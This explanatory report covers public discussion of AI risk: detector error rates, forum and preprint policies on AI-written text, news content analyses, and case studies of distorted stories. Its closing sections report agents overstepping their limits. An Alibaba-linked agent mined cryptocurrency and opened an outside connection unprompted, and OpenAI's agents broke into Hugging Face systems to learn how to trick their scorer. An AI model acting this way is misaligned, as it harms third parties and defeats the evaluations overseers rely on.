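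Pangram says that its commercial detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human-written texts. When Graphite tested Pangram's detector on 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT, it flagged 1.84%, or 184 times the claimed rate. This may overstate the detector's error rate, because Graphite took the articles from a 2026 archive, and some site owners may have rewritten old articles with AI without changing the date. The Pew Research Center used snapshots made in 2021 and 2022, and the commercial detector flagged very few of those pages. The two Pangram detectors agreed on 96% of the pages that both examined, but most of those pages were human-written, so even two poor detectors would often agree. Adjusted for chance, the Pangram detectors' agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

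Machine-written text that detectors miss is harder to measure. Graphite had three leading models write 2,000 articles each, every one from a single instruction, and its three detectors missed fewer than 5% of any model's articles. Graphite did not test articles that a person had revised afterwards, although many careful writers revise what a model drafts.

These errors matter most when someone uses a detector to judge one person. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI.

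### A count of text is not a count of errors

None of these percentages measures how much of the text is false. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* acknowledges that Pangram's study makes no claims about quality, despite the headline. Dolezal and colleagues compared 33 monthly samples of websites to see whether months with more AI text also had more false statements, and found no significant relationship (a correlation of −0.19). Most of the American adults they surveyed believed that AI text was making false information more common, which would have produced a positive correlation. With only 33 months to compare, the study could easily have missed a small effect, but a rapid rise in false statements should have been at least partly visible in the data.

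The researchers did find that AI-generated and AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and much more cheerful in tone. This fits complaints about low-quality content better than complaints about misinformation.

None of the studies separates pages about AI risk from pages on other topics, so they don't show how much of what the public reads about AI risk is machine-written. The closest evidence comes from specialist sites for discussing AI research and safety, and is mostly reports and rules written by their moderators.

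### What arrives at LessWrong

LessWrong is a discussion site where people have argued about the dangers of AI since well before ChatGPT. In July 2025 one of its moderators wrote that the site was getting "like 10-20 new users a day" who claimed to have discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a language model. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a post written at that moderator's request, describes a pattern in which a chatbot names itself, often "Nova", tells the user that their conversations have awakened it, and helps the user write up a new theory of how to make AI safe.

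The moderator's figure of 10 to 20 a day was an impression, and it covered only one kind of submission, not all machine-written posts. In the same discussion, the moderator cited a colleague's table, based on the site's records, that showed an average closer to 8 a day for the latest month, up from less than 1 in earlier periods. This puzzled the moderator, because the morning queue usually held about 30 new users and the team seemed to reject most of them for machine-written text. Delays in clearing the queue might explain part of the difference. About eight months later, the same moderator recalled the original figure as slightly higher, at "15-20 of these a day".

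LessWrong may also receive an unusual share of such posts. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this sort of discovery, and all of them suggested LessWrong. Its numbers therefore may not apply to other forums.

By early 2026 the stories of awakened chatbots had become much rarer. The moderators instead received reports of technical experiments on language models, which used plausible vocabulary but often didn't explain why the experiment mattered. This made the moderators' work harder, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a report was genuine. These moderators are the filter in the earlier example of a reader with time for 20 items a day. Readers never see most of what the moderators reject, so the counts measure the moderators' workload and are weak evidence of what the public believes.

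### Two sets of rules, and then labels

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text. Established users could work with a model if they added significant value and vouched for everything they posted. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

In March 2026, LessWrong's moderators conceded in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that the clause about style in their earlier policy had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they had enforced fairly consistently against newcomers and very inconsistently against everyone else. The new rules require writers to put "LLM output" in a labelled block that names the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it later, and text that a person wrote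 and a model substantially revised. It excludes light editing, computer code, and facts or arguments that a writer found with a model's help but put in their own words. Software now automatically rejects posts that score too high on a detector, including those by established users. The moderators announced that they would lower the threshold, which catches more machine-written posts but also rejects more human ones.

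The moderators' main reason is that readers take statements of confidence or surprise as testimony about what the writer thinks. If a model wrote the sentence, the writer may not hold that view at all. On this argument, a machine-written post can mislead readers even if every fact in it is correct.

The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement and carries many posts about AI risk, first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some who had used it only for research added needless warnings, while others posted barely edited AI text with a note claiming they had revised it thoroughly. Since 3 July 2026 the forum has used Pangram's detector to automatically label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Posts with the lowest scores get no label, and the moderators deliberately set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled. Authors can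 check a draft before publishing it and can dispute the result. A detector error on the EA Forum results in a misleading label, whereas on LessWrong it can keep a post from appearing.

### Objections from people who write well with AI

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected to LessWrong's new rules as soon as they appeared. Nanda often dictates a full draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini along with samples of earlier writing, and edits the output. Read literally, the rules would have required a label on several of Nanda's most popular posts, which Nanda expected readers to take to mean "slop which you should ignore". Rather than label them, Nanda would have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

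The moderators replied that they had not been thinking of dictation, and that all four posts Nanda listed were fine. The site's detector had scored each of them zero. The rule's footnote on what counts as "substantially" edited reads "We'll know it when we see it", so applying the rule still depends heavily on judgement.

Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as fully as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true, and even respected users often get it wrong. The moderators have seen many such cases but gave no count, so readers can't check how often the authors were wrong and how often the moderators just disliked the style.

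Other users had more personal reasons. One relied on Claude to turn unusual thought patterns into ordinary prose, and said that a comment written with its help had received 13 upvotes, while an unaided comment in the same discussion had received 1. A single pair of comments proves very little, but it illustrates how a ban could hurt such users. People who write in a second language face a similar problem. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* advises them that broken English now puts readers off less than chatbot style does. Instead of a ban, one commenter proposed giving AI models their own accounts, somewhat as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so that the models could earn or lose a reputation.

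A stronger objection is that the rules apply to wording, not accuracy. A commenter on the EA Forum noted that someone can accept a model's faulty research, retype it in their own words and pass every detector. In one example from LessWrong, moderators had highlighted a post about solar storms that drew on AI-assisted research, and a critic later reported that an expert had found most of its plasma physics wrong. One moderator tentatively agreed that the post contained more errors than it should have, but still thought its main argument was sound and the complaints about AI were mostly misplaced. Whoever is right about the post, a rule about wording would not have caught the errors. Supporters of labels on the EA Forum answer that they want to know whether they are talking to a person, however good the argument is.

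### Preprint sites

Preprint sites such as arXiv publish papers after a light check, before any peer review. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article summarises other people's work and a position paper argues for a view, so a language model can produce either without running an experiment. But much serious argument about AI risk also appears in these two forms, and newcomers with good papers must now wait for a journal or conference to accept them before posting them in that section.

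In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for leaving unchecked model output in papers of any kind. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said in a statement quoted by 404 Media that authors would be banned for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked the output. Examples include references to papers that do not exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make changes. After the ban, authors may have to get new work through peer review before arXiv will accept it. Researchers may still use models to draft, edit and analyse, according to The Next Web.

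This rule avoids the worst problem with detectors. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv uses detection software to find suspect papers, but the ban depends on evidence that anybody can verify. Readers can confirm that a reference doesn't exist without knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text. However, an author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references can still submit a paper without substance. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts approved of the ban but doubted whether arXiv could enforce it at scale.

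Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held for closer review had risen faster, which put "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. He gave no figures. He said new tools take work to test and install but stay useful only briefly, because models improve and authors adapt.

SocArXiv, a smaller preprint site for the social sciences, temporarily went further. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most new papers about AI for about three months. It turned away tests of AI models, proposals for new ones and theories about the future of AI, but still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case. Its director, Philip Cohen, said the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy that would protect the "epistemic commons" from slop. The policy that followed relies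 on human judgement and does not defer to automated systems, the opposite of the EA Forum's choice. Because the pause applied to papers based on their subject, it also excluded theories about the future of AI written entirely by people.

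## Content analyses of news and social media

A content analysis is a systematic count of what people write or say in a body of articles, posts or videos. Unlike counts of machine-written text, content analyses can show, within limits, which AI risks the public reads about and how well writers explain them. Researchers can also use them to test the complaint that warnings of human extinction crowd every other danger out of the news.

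### How researchers turn articles into numbers

Researchers first choose a sample, such as every article on certain news sites that contains one of 40 AI-related terms. They then write a codebook, a list of defined categories, and coders decide which categories fit each item. People used to do the coding, but now they often code a few hundred items to set a standard and a language model codes the rest. Researchers also use content analysis on parliamentary debates to measure lawmakers' attention.

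Two people coding separately should get the same results, but raw agreement can mislead when a category is rare. Suppose two careless coders each pick 7 of 100 articles at random and label them as being about extinction. They will still agree on about 87 of the 100, because both leave most articles unlabelled. Researchers therefore correct for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

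If coders agree on 95% of the articles and chance alone would produce 87% agreement, they score (0.95 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Researchers check a model by comparing its labels with labels given by people. Precision (*P*) is the share of the items the model selects that are relevant, and recall (*R*) is the share of all relevant items that it selects. The F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), combines the two. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to find Reddit posts about harm from AI. In a check of 100 posts, Gemini found 97% of the relevant posts (recall 0.97), but 30% of the posts it selected were not relevant (precision 0.70), which gives an F1 score of 0.81.

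### Does existential risk get most of the attention?

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) write in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed". They wrote the paper for the Abundance Institute, an American organisation that promotes new technologies. Their evidence is a set of striking examples, including two open letters from the spring of 2023, alarming opinion pieces in leading newspapers, and the TIME cover about the end of humanity. When they repeat the claim later, they cite an article that Weiss-Blatt published on 1 March 2023, three weeks before the first of those letters. The examples prove that prominent outlets ran such pieces, but showing that these pieces got most of the attention would also require counting the coverage of other risks.

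For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched a database of online news from January 2022 to October 2024 for 41 AI-related terms. They limited the results to English-language national news sites with a rating for political leaning, and managed to download 42,853 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 16,312 of these, from 27 countries, as reporting at least one negative effect of AI, then sorted the effects into categories.

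| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

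The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several risks. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, less than 3% of all the AI articles the team downloaded. Seven times as many mentioned societal risks.

These figures are rough estimates because they come from GPT-4o's labels. Two of the researchers coded a test sample of 1,060 effects and agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97, but GPT-4o's labels matched theirs much less well, with an average F1 score of 0.60. The team therefore kept only the six of its twelve categories where the model's recall was at least 0.7. If GPT-4o missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and never applied the label wrongly, the true share would be about 10%, still far below the share for societal risks.

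A bigger problem is that the team could download only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. Several of the technopanic paper's examples come from the Financial Times and The New York Times, which charge most readers for access, and such papers may cover AI differently from free sites. The shares are also averages over almost three years of news, so existential risk could have had the largest share for a few weeks around the open letters but not overall. The count ends almost two years before Coxon's resignation, so it can't settle an argument about coverage in the autumn of 2026.

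"Attention" could also mean readership rather than the number of articles. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that a column about "God-like AI" was the Financial Times' most-read story on the day it appeared. They also quote a Guardian editor who said worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as best-case ones. If each article on existential risk had five times as many readers as each of the other articles in the count, existential risk would still get only 28% of the reading. To reach half, each existential-risk article would need about 13 times as many readers as each of the others. The editor was comparing worst-case scenarios with best-case ones, not with discrimination or job losses, so the fivefold advantage may not apply here.

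If the claim is about the number of articles, it is wrong for free English-language news up to October 2024. It could still be right about front pages or particular weeks, which these studies did not measure.

### Differences between countries and political camps

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a narrower study by the same three researchers, uses the same news database and period but covers only six countries and 12,385 articles that reported negative effects. Its seven categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of risk. The classification was also better, with GPT-4o's labels matching human ones at an F1 score of 0.90 on a sample of 300 effects. Because the two studies draw on much of the same news, the second is not an independent check on the first.

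| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

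The last column counts articles that report misinformation as a danger of AI. It doesn't measure how many articles were themselves misleading.

Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common risk category in South Africa and the United States, while malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation, was the most common in the other four countries. Extinction falls under a broad category covering the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which also includes chatbots with weak safeguards. That category's share was highest in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). In the 27-country study, existential risk had its largest share in Europe and the Middle East (9.0%) and its smallest in Africa.

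Coverage also differs by political leaning, in ways that broad categories can hide. Among American outlets, 36.1% of right-leaning articles and 24.9% of left-leaning ones reported discrimination or toxic content, but the two sides often described different problems. Right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning ones reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against people of colour. Allaham and colleagues found a similar split in the system safety category, where left-leaning outlets wrote about guardrails that users could easily break and right-leaning ones wrote about the annihilation of humankind.

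This could be an early sign of the process that Kahan described, in which a position on a risk becomes a badge of group membership. The gap was small for existential risk, though, which Allaham and colleagues found in 9.1% of right-leaning articles and 6.8% of left-leaning ones across all 27 countries. The figure was 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but such outlets made up only a marginal part of the sample there. All of these articles appeared before Trump called the extinction warnings a hoax, and the pattern may have changed since.

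### What people discuss on social media

Reddit users' complaints about AI are mostly about things that have happened to them. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and classified about 575,000 of them as describing harm from AI. Of these, about 45% expressed frustration with a product, 16% were about wrong or invented answers, and 14% described psychological distress.

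This doesn't show that Reddit users are unconcerned about extinction, because the researchers left out hypothetical harms unless the writer clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress. A calm argument that AI could kill everyone would not count. They also chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of posts about AI harm, so the sample doesn't represent even Reddit as a whole. The posts were also hard to categorize. When two researchers judged the model's category labels on 60 posts, they agreed with each other only 72% of the time before discussing their differences.

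The trends over time may be more useful than the totals. Complaints about AI agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf, rose steeply in early 2026, soon after companies released more capable agents. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted an entire home directory. Studies of news up to 2024 could not have captured this change, and some of what looked speculative in the older articles may have happened since.

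In a study published in *Method, Mind, and Morality* in October 2026, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software to group words that appear in similar contexts, then named the groups themselves without a codebook. One group from Twitter, which they called "Existential Risk", centres on words such as "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe_out". It is one of many, alongside groups about cancer, surveillance, job replacement and robot vacuum cleaners.

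These word groups are useful for mapping a discussion but poor for ranking risks. A news group called "X-risk Campaigns" includes both "doomsday" and "autonomous_weapons", so it mixes predictions that the world will end with opposition to a particular kind of weapon. The frequency of such words also can't be compared with the 7.2% from the 27-country study, because it doesn't measure the share of articles about a risk.

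The researchers also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023, and identified three main debates: how developers should build AI, whether a system is a tool or something like a mind, and how to use the technology, especially whether to slow or speed up its development. Counting risks captures only part of these debates, because two articles about the same danger can support opposite policies.

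### Missing explanations and missing risks

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring quality. It covers 21,773 items about the use of language models in health, published between December 2022 and December 2024 and drawn from American news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The TikTok data stop in August 2024 because of a technical fault. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to record which risks each item mentioned and whether it explained how language models work.

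Few items explained that a language model generates text from probabilities and does not look up facts. The explanation appeared in 31.0% of YouTube videos, but in less than 3% of news items and press releases, 1.1% of Reddit items and 0.2% of TikTok videos. People who have never heard it may treat a chatbot as a search engine and find it hard to see why a fluent answer about a drug could be made up.

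Professional writers mentioned risks far more often than ordinary users did. Risks to information quality, such as made-up answers, appeared in 78.9% of news articles and 76.1% of YouTube videos. These mentions were mostly of isolated wrong answers, and fewer writers discussed how chatbots might affect the relationship between patients and the people who care for them. Only 6.2% of Reddit posts and 3.3% of TikTok videos mentioned risks to that relationship, even though users of both platforms paid particular attention to chatbots as therapists and companions.

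Length explains some of the difference. The median YouTube transcript in the sample has 3,228 words and the median TikTok transcript has 228, so a YouTube presenter has far more room for a warning. The researchers also excluded replies to Reddit posts, where other users may have added warnings. Leaving out a risk is not always a fault, since someone who shares a recipe from ChatGPT, for example, has no obvious duty to discuss the wider risks of AI.

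Still, the tone of these items was mostly positive and grew more so over the two years, which is hard to reconcile with a general panic about AI. News was the exception, at roughly neutral. On health, Zhou and colleagues worry more about unwarranted confidence than about fear. One person told viewers that chatbots were "the doctors you can always trust". That claim is as much hype as any exaggerated warning, and perhaps more immediately dangerous to someone who is ill. The result covers only health, where chatbots have obvious uses, and can't be extended to discussion of extinction.

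Even people who understand the technology may not explain it. In interviews by Anthis and colleagues, AI professionals described simplifying their work for relatives, and one had told family members, "I just sell data." Some also disagreed about basic questions. One participant insisted there was no such thing as bias in an AI, while another said developers could not simply blame the data. Journalists could therefore get incompatible explanations from different professionals.

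### Chatbots described as people

Critics of AI coverage, including Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, often object to language that gives AI human qualities. Zhou and colleagues measured this by removing the name of the AI system from a sentence and using a language model to estimate how likely different pronouns were to fill the gap. In "my chatbot cares about me", for example, a human pronoun fits well in place of "my chatbot". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a human pronoun to that of a non-human one. A score of zero means that the two are equally likely, and if the logarithm is natural, a score of 2 means that the human pronoun is about seven times as likely.

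Most scores fell below zero on every platform, so writers usually described language models as things. Scores varied most on TikTok and Reddit, where some sentences scored around 2 or higher, including one about a user's "ChatGPT therapist". The complaint therefore applies more to a minority of posts than to the coverage as a whole. But the method scores each sentence separately, so it can miss a story that suggests a chatbot has plans of its own without any single high-scoring sentence. Experiments are needed to test whether such wording changes what readers believe.

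### A topic count cannot find a false story

None of these teams checked whether the claims in their samples were true. Rowe and colleagues rated 93% of their model's summaries as "factual", meaning that a summary matched the Reddit post, whether or not the post was accurate. One of their categories is misleading claims about what AI can do, but a post in that category shows that a user felt misled, which is weaker evidence than a test of the product.

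Counting articles by topic does not show whether they are accurate. Two coders could agree to put an accurate report on Anthropic's blackmail tests and a false one claiming that Claude had threatened a real engineer under the same topic, loss of control. Topic counts can also miss subtler errors. The first open letter of 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and parts of it warned about an apocalyptic scenario. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite interviews with early signatories, most of whom did not expect that scenario. An article implying that they all feared extinction would mislead its readers, but a topic count would treat it like any other article about the letter.

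The share of coverage that mentions extinction doesn't show whether the media exaggerate or neglect the risk. Whether 7.2% is too much or too little depends partly on how serious a possibility extinction is, which a count of articles can't settle, although it can be used to correct false claims about the share.

A study of misinformation would have to extract individual claims and compare each with the evidence available on the day of publication. It would also need a separate category for disputed judgements, so that a coder's own view of extinction risk did not decide the result. The checking would probably be affordable, since the AI fact-checker in Huang and colleagues' experiment cost 18 cents per article, or about $2,900 for all 16,312 articles in the 27-country study. Claims about events inside AI companies would be a bigger obstacle, because outsiders often cannot verify them.

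### Who sees false claims

Even an accurate count of false articles does not show how many people read them. In a 2024 review in Nature, Budak and colleagues found that average exposure to such content is low, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe of people with strong reasons to seek it out. They therefore want platforms to focus on this fringe, where exposure and the risk of real-world harm are greatest. They also warn that data are scarce outside the United States and Western Europe.

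Other researchers dispute how reassuring this is. Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’* describes a vigorous academic debate and cites a commentary, also in Nature, that calls online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Part of the difficulty is that content can mislead without being outright false.

*Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (phys.org, 2024) summarises research by Jennifer Allen, David Rand and Duncan Watts, who also worked on the Nature review, into why some Americans avoided the COVID-19 vaccine. False stories were more persuasive to the people who saw them, but posts that cast doubt on the vaccine without being flagged as false did much more damage overall because far more people saw them. For example, if a false story put off 5 of every 100 readers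 and reached 1,000 people, it would change 50 decisions. A misleading headline that put off only 1 in 100 but reached 100,000 people would change 1,000.

Poor material about AI risk is probably more like the headline than the false story, because much of it overstates real research and large news organisations publish some of it. If so, low exposure to outright fabrications is only partly reassuring. The finding about a motivated fringe may apply better to conspiracy theories, such as the belief that companies build AI to make citizens dependent on the state, because people have to seek out most of these theories.

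Interest in AI risk can also spread beyond a fringe within days, as it did when Coxon's post drew 100 million views. Coxon's warning was a disputed judgement, not a falsehood, but a false story published during the same surge of interest could have reached an unusually large audience. To find out whether one did, researchers would need browsing records from those weeks, matched to a list of AI stories already checked for accuracy.

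## Case reports: how particular stories became distorted

A case report follows a single story from its first source through later versions to find where a claim changed and who changed it, whereas content analyses treat each article as a finished item. A case report can show how distortion happens but not how often, because people tend to trace a story only after something has gone wrong with it. It also gives little evidence of how the story affected readers.

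### The drone simulation that never took place

In May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a conference in London on the future of air combat. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned in a talk there against relying too much on AI. The Society published a summary of the talks, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on 1 June. The summary described "one simulated test" in which an AI-enabled drone had to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so it treated the human's refusals as obstacles and "attacked the operator in the simulation".

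No such simulation had taken place. Navy Times (2023) reported that on 2 June an Air Force spokesperson called the scenario "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". The Society added a notice to its website the same day. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the notice, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and the Society said that the thought experiment came from outside the military.

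In correcting the story, the spokesperson said people had probably taken Hamilton's comments out of context, whereas Hamilton admitted that he had described the scenario wrongly. The Society's summary fits Hamilton's explanation better, because it already presented the test as real. PC Gamer described the drone as "going rogue" and added a comparison to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, but its account was otherwise close to the summary. An editor who checked the early stories against the summary would have found that they matched, and would have had to call the Air Force to catch the mistake.

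The correction came quickly but did not reach every copy of the story. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* lists the car site itself among the outlets that had repeated the claim. Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim* opens with the Air Force's denial. But on the day of the denial, someone posted an Instagram video claiming that a drone in training "had a mind of its own". Tuquero (2023) debunked the claim three days later in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*. A copy of the story on DP Tribune still has a headline that presents the simulation as real.

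Hamilton still thought the scenario was possible, according to Tuquero. People can dispute that judgement, and the thought experiment may be a good way to explain it. A simulation would have been evidence that a particular system had behaved this way, but no simulation took place.

### Screenshots from Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and people soon shared screenshots of its more alarming posts. Even a genuine screenshot can mislead, because it shows one post without showing how it was chosen. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from the site's 100 largest communities between 27 January and 18 February. If only one in 1,000 of those posts was alarming, anyone looking for a frightening example would still have had about 360 to choose from.

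The researchers sorted the English posts and comments that had some substance by subject:

| Subject | Share of posts | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Economy and finance | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Community and social | 14.9% | 13.8% |
| Governance and moderation | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Philosophy and opinion | 10.3% | 12.2% |
| Arts and entertainment | 7.6% | 9.5% |
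| Lifestyle and wellness | 5.4% | 2.6% |

Agents on Moltbook wrote about their own identity, abilities or experiences in 21.3% of posts. Nearly half of all comments did little more than acknowledge another post, promote something or fill space. The busiest 1% of agents, fewer than 500 accounts, produced 76% of all posts and comments.

Among posts and comments that expressed any emotion, fear was the most common, at 42.6%. This seems to support the alarm, but software assigned the labels from the wording alone. Dube and colleagues suggest that agents sound distressed about their own condition because they learned to write from text about human experience. The researchers also inspected OpenClaw, the software that runs most of the agents, and concluded that a post depends mainly on the text the agent is given when it writes: a file describing its identity, a set of instructions, stored notes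 and other posts. A screenshot of a post shows almost none of this text.

The study is good evidence against the idea that agents on Moltbook mostly discussed themselves. It is weaker evidence about the frightening posts, because it has no separate category for posts hostile to people, which could be rare or fairly common within any of its subject categories. The study also came late, appearing in March after posting had peaked on 7 February and fallen sharply. By then several academic papers had presented the agents' exchanges as evidence that they were deliberating or learning from one another. Dube and colleagues think that in most of these exchanges the agents were responding to nearby text, with no lasting memory of who had written it.

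### How a cryptocurrency miner gained a motive

On 7 March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* said that "we saw something similar with the Moltbook saga". The comparison is loose, because the Moltbook agents in its example had only chatted about their work and cryptocurrency, while the new story concerned unauthorised actions on a company's computers.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how they built a coding agent called ROME. In a short passage on safety, they reported that a firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in, but then found that the times of the alerts matched records of the agent's activity. They concluded that the agent had diverted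 computing power to mining and opened a connection to an outside computer, although no prompt had asked for these actions and the tasks didn't require them. The researchers called these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

That phrase is puzzling because a side effect doesn't have to serve any goal. In writing on AI safety, an instrumental goal is one a system pursues because it helps with a further goal, as money would help with almost any plan. The researchers may have meant that the agent wanted money for its task, or only that mining happened along the way. The passage includes no reasoning by the agent that would settle this. The phrase is a good example of the double meanings that LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni warn about, although nothing suggests that the researchers chose the word "instrumental"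 to impress anyone.

The story spread widely about two months after the paper appeared, when Alexander Long, head of the AI company Pluralis, drew attention to the passage on X, according to The Cryptonomist (2026). Several retellings then chose the more dramatic reading of the ambiguous passage. The LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* said that the model "simply concluded" that money would help it complete its task. *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (Oramas, 2026) gave a similar motive but qualified it with "apparently". Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) was more careful about what the agent had done, but it immediately introduced the theory that powerful AI systems will seek resources and survival whatever their purpose, and a hurried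 reader could easily mistake that theory for the finding.

Some LessWrong readers noticed the added motive. One marked the post down "for overstating the findings", because nobody outside the team had confirmed the event and the paper did not justify its claimed cause. Another pointed out that the passage is in a part of the paper about preparing training data, so the model responsible might have been one that produced examples for ROME to learn from. Someone at Pangram ran the paper through its detector, which classed most of the text as human-written but the passage about the agent as AI-written. That is a weak reason to doubt the event, since an engineer could have asked a model to write up real records.

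Writers who tried to calm the story down also made mistakes. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rightly warned readers against imagining a conscious decision to mine. It then said the agent mined to earn a higher reward, but the passage contains no evidence of this. It also described the behaviour as worrying because it "wasn't seen in the training stage". In fact, the behaviour took place on the training servers. The researchers had written only that the first sign of it came from a firewall and not from their training curves, which are graphs of a model's progress.

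The strangest version is *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. An AI model wrote the text. The summary is reasonably accurate, but the explanation of why the event counts as an incident is about a wrongful-death lawsuit, deleted emails, cloud outages and AI-powered toys, none of which involved ROME. Its source was probably a news round-up that mentioned them all. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views, but anyone who used this one to count harms would attribute to ROME harms that other systems caused.

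A reader of the LessWrong post then found what they took to be Alibaba's own follow-up on X. According to the follow-up, someone had asked a model to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and the model departed from its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. This reportedly happened inside an isolated test environment and affected nothing outside it. If so, the agent badly misjudged its task but was not trying to acquire money. However, this explanation conflicts with the paper, where the researchers described activity outside the intended environment and a connection to an external address.

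Four months later, OpenAI's agents undoubtedly left a test environment and reached other companies' computers. That incident made the general worry more credible, but it did not confirm the story about ROME. Two outside research groups read about 1,300 transcripts of what OpenAI's agents had done, whereas the public evidence on ROME is mainly a few paragraphs and a post that contradicts them.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

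On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Willison records that the company had not yet identified the model responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off and no direct access to the internet. Its preliminary explanation was that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions".

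The standard story became that an AI had stolen the answers to an exam, but this was wrong about the main motive. On 26 August two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation they had carried out at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to the two groups, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task before they attacked. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked and then trick it, although some agents looked for solutions to particular tasks.

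The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found an answer. The attack on Hugging Face earned the agents no marks.

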